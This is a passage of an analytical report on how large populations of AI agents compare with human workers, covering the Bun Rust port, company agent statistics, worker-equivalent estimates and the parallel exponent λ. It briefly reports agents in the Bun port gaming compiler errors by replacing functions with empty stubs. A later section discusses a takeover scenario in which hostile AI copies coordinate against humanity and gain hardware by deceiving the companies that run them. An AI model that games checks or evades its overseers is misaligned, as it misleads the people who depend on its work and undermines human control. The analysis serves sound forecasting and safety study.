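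According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating the files took only about two of the 11 days, and none of the translated code worked yet. Agents then had to remove circular dependencies between parts of the program, which required a plan for the whole program. This revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents could divide up by file. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions.

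The failing tests then became the next tasks. Agents cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days, but needed another day and a half to clear the rest on Linux, and longer on Windows. The last failures were probably harder than average, and there were soon too few to keep every agent busy.

Sumner's records also show why commits are a poor measure of progress. In one hour of the translation, three commits added about 250,000 lines, while 695 commits in the busiest hour two days later added 44,000. Cursor's 1,000 commits an hour could represent a lot of progress or very little.

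### Agents across whole companies

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic also analyzed more than a billion decisions by its agents that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. Agents may have spent some of the time between decisions waiting for tests or experiments, so the number of running agents can overstate how many are busy.

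Anthropic estimated from internal messages and documents that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. However, Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling of its research speed that it could attribute to AI.

Amdahl's law shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of the total time, and agents now finish them instantly. If everything else takes as long as before, research becomes about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to eliminate half the original time. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

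OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization as of mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this equals about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) describes this as more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI measured the agents' running time, not their output.

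Agent use also varies widely among OpenAI's researchers. The median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth use more than $7,000. An average across the organization is therefore a poor guide to how a typical researcher works.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded, excluding tasks with an uncertain outcome. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. If each agent needs help several times a day, the number of agents a researcher can usefully run depends on how quickly they can understand and respond to each problem. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning.

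Agents may also make it easier for people to work together. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Answering colleagues' technical questions is part of the work of coordinating a large organization, so agents could make the organization more efficient by answering such questions, even if agents worked poorly in teams themselves.

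### More code than finished products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the upper figure, developers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding.

Coding is only one step in making a release, which could explain most of the gap. If writing code took 36% of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else changed, releases would become 1.3 times as frequent. Design, review and testing would then take up most of the remaining time. Developers may also be putting more into each release or starting projects that they later abandon. If releases are getting larger or better, the number of releases understates the benefit.

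The Bun port had a similar delay. Sumner merged the new code on May 14, but when he published his account on July 8, the code was still available only in a preview version. In the meantime, the team had completed 11 rounds of security review and begun round-the-clock testing with automatically generated inputs on all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. The team fixed all 19 known regressions from the port. One came from a line of code that ran in every Zig build but that Rust left out of release builds.

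But people were already using the code before its official release. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had run on the new version since June 17, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy. The team may have delayed the public release out of caution, in which case the delay is a poor measure of how much work remained.

OpenAI's researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments each, but the company similarly warns that it expects overall research progress to rise more slowly than those numbers. Its available computing power has also grown, so agents may not account for all the extra experiments.

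### Missing comparisons

We can't determine the agents' parallel efficiency from these reports because nobody repeated a project with fewer agents. Carlini's 16 agents used 32 agent-weeks, but we don't know how long one agent would have needed to build the same compiler. The only figure that resembles an efficiency is for Lin's first design at Cursor, which he abandoned.

Sumner thought the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. That is one person's estimate of a project his team would never have attempted by hand. Even if he is right, the comparison doesn't show whether the agents were fast because each one works quickly or because 64 of them worked well together. The reports also don't give how many hours people spent supervising in total. Carlini put most of his effort into tests and feedback for the agents, and Sumner monitored his workflows for most of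 the 11 days.

Companies are also more likely to publish successes than failures. Anthropic sells the model that wrote the compiler, Cursor sells coding agents, and Sumner has worked for Anthropic since it bought Bun in December 2025. All three engineers described mistakes, but a company that spent $165,000 on a failed port would have less reason to write about it. The controlled comparison by Lyu and colleagues avoided this bias by selecting tasks at random, and it found that subagents added only a few points at several times the cost.

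Outsiders also can't inspect the records behind the company-wide figures. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey about how people used the company's model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

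The choice of projects probably favored large teams as well. Agents working on the compiler and Bun could tell whether their work was correct without asking anyone, because both projects had extensive tests and an existing program to compare with, neither of which most research has.

The Bun port would be a good project to repeat because the original code, tests and translation rules already exist. A company could run the same workflows with 4, 16 and 64 agents and record how long each group took to pass every test. If each run used about as many tokens as the original, the three runs would cost roughly half a million dollars in total.

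## How many human workers an AI population amounts to

Repeating the Bun port with 4, 16 and 64 agents would show how well agents scale, but not how many programmers each group could replace. Forecasters have nevertheless compared populations of millions of AIs with human workers.

In the 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems with ordinary human abilities could endanger civilization through their numbers alone. He assumed that a developer would need 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the first system able to do anything a person can do from a computer, and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy. The same amount of computation used in training could run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. This equals several hundred million copies running for a year each, which Karnofsky put at 5–10% of the world's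 working-age population.

The count depends heavily on the assumed cost of running a copy. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, but used a running cost ten times lower than its central estimate. With the central estimate and the same training cost, there would be about 30 million copies. But he noted that using all of the report's central assumptions would raise the count. He also counted each copy as one person, although a copy that never stops works 8,760 hours a year and a full-time employee works about 2,000. In hours of work, 300 million copies would equal about 1.3 billion employees.

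In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei defined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. To explain the danger, he asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses who take ten cognitive actions for each one a person takes. He used the 50 million as a thought experiment and did not derive it from a number of chips. In June 2026, he wrote that such a country was likely if AI kept improving with computing power at the same rate for another year or two.

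### From tokens to workdays

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could already run. It first used two methods to estimate how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 model generated each day.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many tokens GPT-5 handled and arrived at a median of 19 trillion a day. The first was based on OpenAI's hardware. The company had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, for running its models. These could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on customers' activity. ChatGPT probably handled about 4 billion messages a day, at an assumed 4,000 tokens each, and other companies' use of the model might add a quarter to that, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day.

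Converting tokens into workdays is harder. If people think at about 380 words a minute, they get through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But this assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

Epoch AI therefore also looked at software tasks that METR had timed people on. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour workday. At that rate, the AI population amounts to 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining this conversion with the earlier one, Epoch AI got a median of 7 million worker-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

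The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, so the estimate barely constrains the answer. Much of the uncertainty is about how much human work a token corresponds to, which varies by task. If human thinking is also measured in tokens, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer than a person would need, but it may need many more than a person to debug a program. If a model succeeds only half the time, each finished task also takes twice as many tokens, and someone has to check which attempts worked.

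The 7 million figure also applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do. A company whose AI can do as much debugging as 7 million workers can't use that capacity to negotiate a contract if the model is bad at negotiating. Epoch AI warned that its estimate did not mean OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million employees.

### Comparing chips with brains

An older method divides the available computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs almost 10²⁰ a day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would match about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI's median estimate is 60 to 70 times as high.

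Part of this gap comes from working hours. The brain method compares chips and brains that both run all day, but a person works only about eight hours a day. Counting each brain equivalent as three workers raises the result to about 350,000 workers and shrinks the gap to a factor of 20.

The rest comes mostly from the large amount of computation the method attributes to a brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the speed of human thought, a little over eight tokens a second, GPT-5 would need 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, which is 200 to 1,000 times less. A brain sees, hears and controls a body, so much of its capacity may go to things a language model never does. Yudkowsky's count of neurons, synapses and firings implies a higher figure for the brain, 10¹⁶ operations a second, which would reduce the 100,000 brains to about 10,000.

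Prices offer another way to compare chips with workers. The blogger Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, used the cost of AI runs on METR's tasks to estimate that one H100 does as much work in half an hour as an expert does in an hour, again only on tasks that models can already do. The table applies each method to the 480,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate. The price-based and brain-based figures assume that chips run all day and people work eight hours.

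| Method | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Tokens, at the speed of human thought | 80 million |
| Tokens, from METR's tasks | 2.4–24 million |
| Epoch AI's combined median | 7 million |
| Milkweed's rate, from prices | 2.9 million |
| Brain computation, at 10¹⁵ operations a second | 350,000 |

The price method's estimate falls within the range from METR's tasks, but this is weak confirmation because both methods rely on the same kind of software task. Prices also include the AI company's profit, so Milkweed's rate may understate how much work a chip can do.

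### More chips and billions of workers

OpenAI has added many chips since Epoch AI made its estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. It used roughly half of its 2025 computing to serve customers and the rest for research and training. At the earlier rate of 7 million workers per 480,000 chips, half of the December total, or about 870,000 chips, would provide about 13 million worker-equivalents.

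Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI had another 4.4 million H100-equivalents between them. If all five companies used half their chips to run models, and ran them as efficiently as OpenAI ran GPT-5, they would have about 45 million worker-equivalents. The number has probably risen since, because OpenAI alone has committed to spending about three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025.

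These updates change only the number of chips. Newer models can do more kinds of work, but a model that thinks for longer uses more tokens per task. If a new model uses twice as many tokens for the same work and each token takes as much computation as before, the same chips provide half as many workers.

The human workforce is still far larger. UN News (2026) reports an International Labour Organization projection that 186 million people, or 4.9% of the labor force, will be unemployed in 2026, which implies that about 3.6 billion people will have jobs. OpenAI's 13 million worker-equivalents would add about 0.4% to that workforce, and the 45 million for all five companies would add about 1.2%.

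The AI workforce could quickly catch up with the human one if models become cheaper to run. Milkweed estimated that all the chips in the world could replace about 1% of a billion knowledge workers in 2025. If running costs fell tenfold each year, this would rise to 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. The price of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from roughly $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in less than two years. But this is the price of a fixed level of ability, and tasks that older models can't do require newer, more expensive ones.

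### A small population at first

*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* argues that the first AI systems to match top human experts by thinking for longer on each task might be so expensive that few copies could run.

In its example, a developer can afford to spend $15 million an hour on computing. A top expert costs $300 an hour, and an AI that matches one costs ten times as much, or $3,000, so the developer can run 5,000 such AIs at once. Each works about four times as many hours as a person, so together they amount to 20,000 experts. By contrast, GPT-5 cost about $1 to $10 for work that takes a software engineer an hour.

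The shortage might not last. If efficiency improved 50-fold in a year, 20,000 experts would become a million. The post's author later commented that the shortage might last three months or less.

Another commenter thought counting "human equivalents" was a fine simplification for many analyses, but warned that it could mislead if an AI's abilities are uneven. An AI might, for example, be very good at running many experiments but bad at deep conceptual thinking. The author replied that the count still gives a lower bound if an AI is at least as good as top experts at everything. Current models don't meet that condition because they are worse than people at some tasks, so a separate count for each kind of task would be more informative for them.

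### Speed and numbers on one shared problem

Worker-equivalents measure the total amount of work an AI population can do. Seven million copies at human speed and 140,000 copies at 50 times human speed do the same amount of work. On a single problem, however, the smaller population is more useful because it loses less to crowding.

The parallel exponent λ lets us convert such a population into people. Suppose n copies work on one problem, each s times as fast as a person. By the definition of λ, n people would progress as fast as one person sped up n^λ times. If the copies do everything s times as fast, including talking to each other, they progress s·n^λ times as fast as one person. A group of H people progresses H^λ times as fast. The two groups therefore match when

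s·n^λ = H^λ,

and raising both sides to the power 1/λ gives

H = n·s^(1/λ).

If the copies work at human speed, s is 1 and a million copies equal a million people, whatever λ is, because crowding slows both groups equally. But if each copy is ten times as fast and λ is 0.5, each copy is worth 100 people, because it takes 100 people to work ten times as fast as one.

A low λ therefore makes fast copies equivalent to more people. Although crowding also makes the copies less productive, people can match the copies' speed only by adding more people, and each added person contributes less when λ is low.

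In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) forecasts that a leading AI company will run about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. The forecast accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. The table converts both this population and Amodei's imagined 50 million geniuses at ten times human speed into numbers of people, treating a genius as an ordinary worker.

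| λ | One million copies at 50 times human speed | 50 million copies at ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million people | 500 million people |
| 0.75 | 184 million | 1.1 billion |
| 0.5 | 2.5 billion | 5 billion |
| 0.4 | 17.7 billion | 15.8 billion |

At λ = 1, Amodei's country is worth ten times as many people as the population in AI 2027. At λ = 0.4, the AI 2027 population, which is smaller and faster, is worth slightly more than Amodei's country and equals almost five times the number of people who currently have jobs.

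Running AI copies faster also means running fewer of them on the same chips. Dean estimated that 1,000 of the specialized chips he expected in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The slow copies would produce about 15 times as much text in total, so they would be much better for separate jobs. On one shared problem, however, the fast copies gain a factor of 30 from their speed, while the slow ones gain a factor of 440^λ from their numbers. These gains are equal when λ is about 0.56. At λ = 0.5, the fast copies would make progress 1.4 times as fast as the slow ones. At λ = 0.75, the slow copies would make progress 3.2 times as fast as the fast ones.

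Dean guessed that companies would compromise on about 300,000 copies running at 20 times human speed on average during 2027. In the forecast, companies then shift slightly towards speed in 2028, as additional copies become less useful.

### If AI copies and people scale differently

The conversion so far assumes that AI copies lose as much to crowding as people do. If the AI exponent is a and the human exponent is h, the groups match when s·n^a = H^h, so

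H = (s·n^a)^(1/h).

If h and a are both 0.5, a million copies running at 50 times human speed equal 2.5 billion people. If h stays at 0.5 but a is 0.4, the copies progress 50 × 251, or about 12,600, times as fast as one person. Matching that would take 12,600², or about 158 million, people. If a is 0.6, it would take almost 40 billion. Changing the AI exponent, a, by 0.1 in either direction therefore changes the answer by a factor of about 16.

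### Why the answer is fragile

Nobody has measured λ across the range of group sizes that this conversion needs. In H = n·s^(1/λ), λ affects only the ratio of the two group sizes, H/n = s^(1/λ). In the example, this ratio is how many times larger a workforce of a million people would have to be to progress 50 times as fast on one problem. Experiments with teams of 32 and software projects with at most a few thousand contributors are too small to show this. Economic studies cover larger workforces, but those people work on many problems at once.

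Some published values of λ give absurd results. At λ = 0.2, the average that Neves and Sequeira found, a million copies at 50 times human speed would equal about 300 trillion people. The formula was fitted to modest changes in research effort, so its result for a 50-fold change in speed is poor evidence of how powerful such a population would be.

There may also be no number of people equivalent to the copies. Suppose a project contains a chain of steps that would take people four years, however many of them work on it. Copies that do every step 50 times as fast could finish the chain in about a month, which no number of people could do.

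However, copies may not do every step 50 times as fast, and small changes in s matter a great deal when λ is low. Suppose human researchers spend half of a project's time waiting for experiments that take just as long for an AI. Copies that think 50 times as fast would still need 51% of the total time, so they would finish about twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, a million of them would equal 3.8 million people instead of 2.5 billion.

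This problem is likely to arise in AI research, where experiments need the same scarce chips that run the AI copies. Dean expects the leading company in late 2027 to spend 35% of its computing on experiments and only 6% on running AI researchers, because running more of them would leave too little computing for their experiments. Amodei notes that the physical world, or the software a model uses, may also limit its speed.

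The speed of human thought is also uncertain. Dean's "50 times human speed" means 500 words a second, which puts human thought at ten words a second. Epoch AI's figure is 380 words a minute, or only about six a second. The detailed table in Dean's forecast has a smaller and slower AI population than its summary, with 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second. At about three quarters of a word per token, each copy runs at 32 times human speed by Dean's measure and 51 times by Epoch AI's. With λ = 0.5, that population is equivalent to about 600 million people by the first measure and 1.6 billion by the second.

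Longer working hours, by contrast, raise the estimate. A copy that works around the clock puts in about four times as many hours as an employee, so one that thinks 50 times as fast as a human makes 200 times as much progress in a calendar year. At λ = 0.5, a million such copies would equal 40 billion people working normal hours.

### Jobs, research fields and contests

The right conversion depends on what someone wants to compare. If the question is how many of the world's separate jobs AI could do, crowding on a shared problem hardly matters, because a copy that answers one customer's letter doesn't get in the way of a copy that answers another's. The number of worker-equivalents is then the number of copies times their speed. The population in AI 2027 would amount to 50 million workers, or 200 million after allowing for the copies' longer hours, compared with 3.6 billion people in work.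 Many of those people do things that software can't do alone, such as laying bricks or nursing patients.

A research field employs far fewer people than the whole economy. Epoch AI estimated that the leading AI companies had about 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers. Dean projected that the leading company would use about 4% of its computing in 2026 to automate research. If OpenAI had used that share of its chips in December 2025, it would have had about a million worker-equivalents at the GPT-5 rate, or about 100 for every employee of the leading AI companies.

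But 100 times as many workers don't make research 100 times as fast. If the AI workers think at human speed and can do all the work, they progress 100^λ times as fast as the employees, which is 32 times as fast at λ = 0.75 and ten times at λ = 0.5. A low λ reduces the advantage of AI here because the advantage comes from the number of workers instead of their speed. GPT-5 could do only part of a researcher's job, so even the tenfold figure would be too high.

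In a contest between AIs and humanity, both sides have to do many things at once. Karnofsky argued that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. But most people would have to keep growing food, running hospitals and doing their other jobs. If 1% of the world's workers, or 36 million people, tried to stop a million hostile copies working at 50 times human speed, the copies would do as much work as 50 million people, so the sides would be fairly even. Total work is the relevant comparison if the contest consists of thousands of separate tasks, such as protecting one company's computers after another. If the contest depends on which side first solves a single problem, and λ is 0.5, the copies would progress about eight times as fast.

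Neither calculation accounts for shutdowns or growth in the number of copies, which would both affect a contest. People can shut down servers, so the copies would need hardware that people couldn't reach. Karnofsky suggested that they might get it by recruiting human allies or deceiving the companies that run them. But the copies could also earn money and rent more chips, so their numbers might grow while the number of people stayed the same.

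The comparison also requires the AIs to act as one side. Karnofsky assumed that the AIs, including those that people were trying to use for their own defense, would coordinate against humanity. If only one company's copies coordinated, the population would be much smaller. OpenAI, which probably had the most computing power of the five companies in December 2025, had about 28% of their combined total.

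## Whether the human penalty carries over to AI copies, and how forecasters model it

How many human workers an AI population is equivalent to depends heavily on its parallel exponent, which nobody has measured for millions of copies. Forecasters therefore start from research on human groups and ask how copies of one AI model would differ from human colleagues.

### What copies can do that people can't

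A new researcher has to learn a field, a company's tools and a project's history, and Brooks counted this training as added work that grows with the team. Trammell points out that new AI copies can start with the same weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the same context. They can also share code and experiment logs without years of education. He thinks the move from human to automated research could therefore bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together productively.

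Each copy still has to read what the others have found. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models how this slows progress. Suppose each researcher acts once per period on average, either making an advance if they are at the frontier of knowledge or catching up if they are behind it. Right after an advance, only the person who made it is at the frontier, and every action that doesn't produce another advance brings one more person there. With N researchers, the next advance takes about √(πN/2) actions, which is 40 for a thousand researchers and 1,250 for a million. A thousand researchers therefore make 25 advances per period, and a million make 800. Progress grows as the square root of the number of researchers, so λ is 0.5.

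Copies might read much faster than they make discoveries. If catching up took a hundredth of the time in this model, a million copies would make about 8,000 advances per period instead of 800. But the penalty would remain, with λ still about 0.5 for any population well above a few hundred, because most copies would still be catching up when the next advance arrived. The model's assumption of a single frontier is pessimistic, since real researchers can work on separate problems and ignore most of each other's results.

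Copies also don't get worse as their number grows, whereas a company that hires quickly has to accept weaker researchers. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, gave this as a reason to expect a smaller penalty for AI. He added that salaries rise when a field expands, which makes the penalty in human research look larger than it is. Copies aren't paid salaries, but chip prices may rise if every developer wants more copies at once.

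Human researchers can leave to start a competitor, but AI models presumably won't. According to Trammell, some economic growth models suggest that this difference would greatly help technology develop. But even if each company's copies stay together, separate companies can still duplicate each other's work. If five companies secretly make the same discovery, the work is done five times, whether by people or copies. Staff who change jobs also carry ideas between companies, so an industry of copies that never leave could even duplicate more work than today's does.

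### Copies that think alike

In an online debate about whether AI systems doing AI research would lead to explosive progress, one participant imagined duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a leading AI company. Every copy would be as good as the original, so the participant expected output to rise almost in proportion to the number of copies. A critic agreed that this would hold for the first few copies, but thought a large company made up entirely of Avas would share all her blind spots.

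Trammell considers this a severe limitation of current models. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the answers of any number of copies is no more accurate than averaging two independent answers. Using copies of five differently trained models would raise that limit to ten independent answers, if errors had the same correlation within each model and none between models.

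Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to produce such variety, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains. AI teams could then become more diverse than human ones. But the advantage of starting with identical knowledge would shrink, since differently trained copies have more to explain to each other. The best amount of variety probably depends on whether the group can check its answers automatically.

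### Limited compute for experiments

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which uses scarce chips. If a company already has more good ideas than it can test, another researcher is useful mainly for choosing better experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that it makes sense to run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's.

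That goes too far if extra researchers can get more out of each experiment, for example by finding bugs before a run starts or stopping a failed run early. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much this would help in a scenario where 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. The copies had their own chips, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate.

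| Researcher | Estimates | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 years; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10; 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3; 5–10 |

Forethought summarized the estimates as a speed-up by a factor of 2 to 20, and the researchers stressed how uncertain they were. They disagreed especially about how much it would help to allocate people and chips better. One thought this could speed up a project by a factor of 10 to 100, another by only 5%. The sample is small, and it is probably unrepresentative because the interviewers chose all five researchers from their own professional networks.

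Every speed-up in the table is below 30, the speed of a single copy. If crowding were the only problem, the company could leave 29 of every 30 copies idle and still work 30 times as fast, so even a λ of zero can't explain the estimates. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments. One also worried about crowding, because the copies might have to review each other's code.

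Economists can represent the shortage of compute by treating it as a complement to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other, and they are complements when σ is below 1. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, research effort is

effort = 2 / (1/L + 1/C),

where L is labor and C is compute for experiments, both relative to what the company would otherwise have. If C stays at 1, effort can't exceed 2, however much labor the company adds. With σ = 1, effort is √(L × C) and has no upper limit. With σ = 2, labor can replace compute even more easily.

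In the interview scenario, labor rises by a factor of 30 × 30^λ, which is 117 at λ = 0.4 and 385 at λ = 0.75. The table shows how much research effort would rise.

| Elasticity of substitution | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| σ = 1 | 11 | 20 |
| σ = 2 | 35 | 106 |

Forethought's range of 2 to 20 covers the first two rows. If compute and labor are strong complements, λ hardly matters, because even the lower value gives the company far more labor than it can use.

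The evidence on σ is contradictory. One analysis examined how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024, and found a σ of about 2.6. When the analysts instead counted how many experiments each company could run near the size of its largest models, σ came out at −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all. They preferred the second version but warned that they had guessed many of the wage and compute figures.

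The two versions differ in whether small experiments can replace large ones. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and James Tillman, discusses advances that help only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Automated researchers limited to small experiments could try such a design, see no benefit and abandon it.

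*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a milder assumption about compute. It measures the growth of research effort by adding up the growth of human labor, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI models, each weighted by its share of spending. If running AI copies took 10% of the budget and that share stayed constant, ten times as many copies would raise research effort by only 26% (10^0.1 = 1.26). This way of relating research effort to progress fits steady growth but, according to the paper, probably won't hold if self-improvement disrupts that growth.

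More chips would not remove every delay. Trammell notes that training runs consist partly of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. A company with more chips can run more experiments side by side, but it needs better technology, such as faster chips, to shorten each one. It also could not avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters of one bit each has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many even to store.

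People also remain a bottleneck until AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with α, the share of tasks AI can do, and σ, which measures how well one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, unlimited compute can raise research capacity by a factor of at most (1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ)). If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is 100 at σ = 0.5. The maximum falls to 10 as σ approaches zero, which is also the limit under Amdahl's law when a tenth of the work can't be divided.

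### The values forecasters use

Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI might advance used a λ of 0.7. One commenter found that lowering it to 0.1 moved the forecast date back by only two or three years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75.

Davidson later said he would use a median of about 0.4, but admitted that there was little evidence to determine the value. He mentioned that the researcher Tamay Besiroglu saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research objected that, at 0.4, a thousand researchers of average skill at OpenAI would be only as good as one of them working 16 times as fast, which he found very implausible. At 0.2, they would be only as good as one working four times as fast, which he thought even crazier.

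But Greenblatt found 0.4 quite plausible for a change in the size of an existing laboratory. At that value, a thousand researchers would get as much done as a hundred working 2.5 times as fast. His own median for such changes was about 0.55, so the two forecasters disagree less about growing companies than their first exchange suggests.

Greenblatt and Davidson may also have meant different things by λ. Greenblatt wanted to compare more researchers with faster ones, and he suspected that Davidson's value also included the shortage of compute. Suppose ten times as many researchers provide 6.3 times as much useful labor, which corresponds to a λ of 0.8. If progress rises only as the square root of labor because the number of chips is fixed, progress will be 2.5 times as fast. Someone who looked only at headcount and progress would calculate a λ of 0.4. Adding a separate compute bottleneck to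 a model with that λ would count the shortage twice.

| Source of the value | λ | Speed-up from ten times as many researchers | From a thousand times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 5.6 | 178 |
| Davidson's 2023 model | 0.7 | 5.0 | 126 |
| Greenblatt's median for existing companies | 0.55 | 3.5 | 45 |
| Davidson's later median | 0.4 | 2.5 | 16 |

Forecasts that fit past growth equally well can differ greatly depending on the value of λ. In the scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, effective research effort grows about fivefold a year once AI contributes as much as people do. After a decade, technology is about 50 times as productive, a gain that would take more than 300 years at the usual rate. If λ were 0.4, β would have to be 1.28 to match the same history, and the decade's gain would be roughly 13-fold, or about 200 years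 of ordinary progress. The gain is smaller because growth is slower in the early years. The long-run growth rate is the same in both cases, since it depends only on λ/β.

Forecasters also have to decide whether λ applies to speed. One commenter on Davidson's 2023 model imagined an AI that automates half of the research cycle, so that the same number of researchers work twice as fast. This adds no workers to coordinate, but the model raises the whole research input to the power λ, so at λ = 0.7 it counts a doubling of speed as only a 1.6-fold improvement. A model that keeps the number of copies separate from their speed avoids this error.

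AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, does describe numbers and speed separately. About 200,000 copies run at 50 times human speed when AI first matches the best human researchers. If a company had 4,000 human staff, the copies would outnumber them 50 to 1 and multiply its labor input by 50 × 50^λ, which is 239 at λ = 0.4 and 940 at λ = 0.75. Trammell notes that the group's AI Futures Model also includes "research taste", which can improve as each copy becomes more intelligent. Better taste could speed up research without adding copies to coordinate.

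### Slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses this population in a thought experiment. The experiment starts with how much slower research would be if today's companies had much less labor, rather than with a guess at how much faster automated research would be. Three imaginary companies use the same total computing, 10 million H100-years.

| Company | Researchers and engineers | Working time | Quality |
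|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | One week | All at the median of a leading AI company |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | One year | Similar to a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All as good as the world's 100 best |

NormalCorp represents an ordinary AI company, and AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent AI copies that do 50 years of work in one year. NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves, by the post's guess. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, so it should also speed up progress at least about tenfold, with a best guess of 20 times. Anyone who doubts that automation would speed up research much should therefore explain why SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, or why the two steps differ.

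Crowding is one possible difference, because adding workers usually helps a large group less than a small one. The post allows for this by giving NormalCorp five times as many workers as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp 50 times as many as NormalCorp. Both increases have an effect of about a factor of three if λ is 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second (5^0.7 = 3.1 and 50^0.3 = 3.2).

With the 50-fold difference in time, each step therefore multiplies labor by about 160, before counting differences in quality. The expected gains of 10 and 20 are far smaller, mostly because total compute stays the same. Crowding reduces the gains much less, as in the interviews.

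A week may also be unnaturally short for people to work on anything, since they need time to get started. The post suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks or trying to ignore this startup time. It also sets aside whether a training run would fit into a week. This simplifies the comparison, but it then can't show how much serial depth would limit AutomatedCorp.

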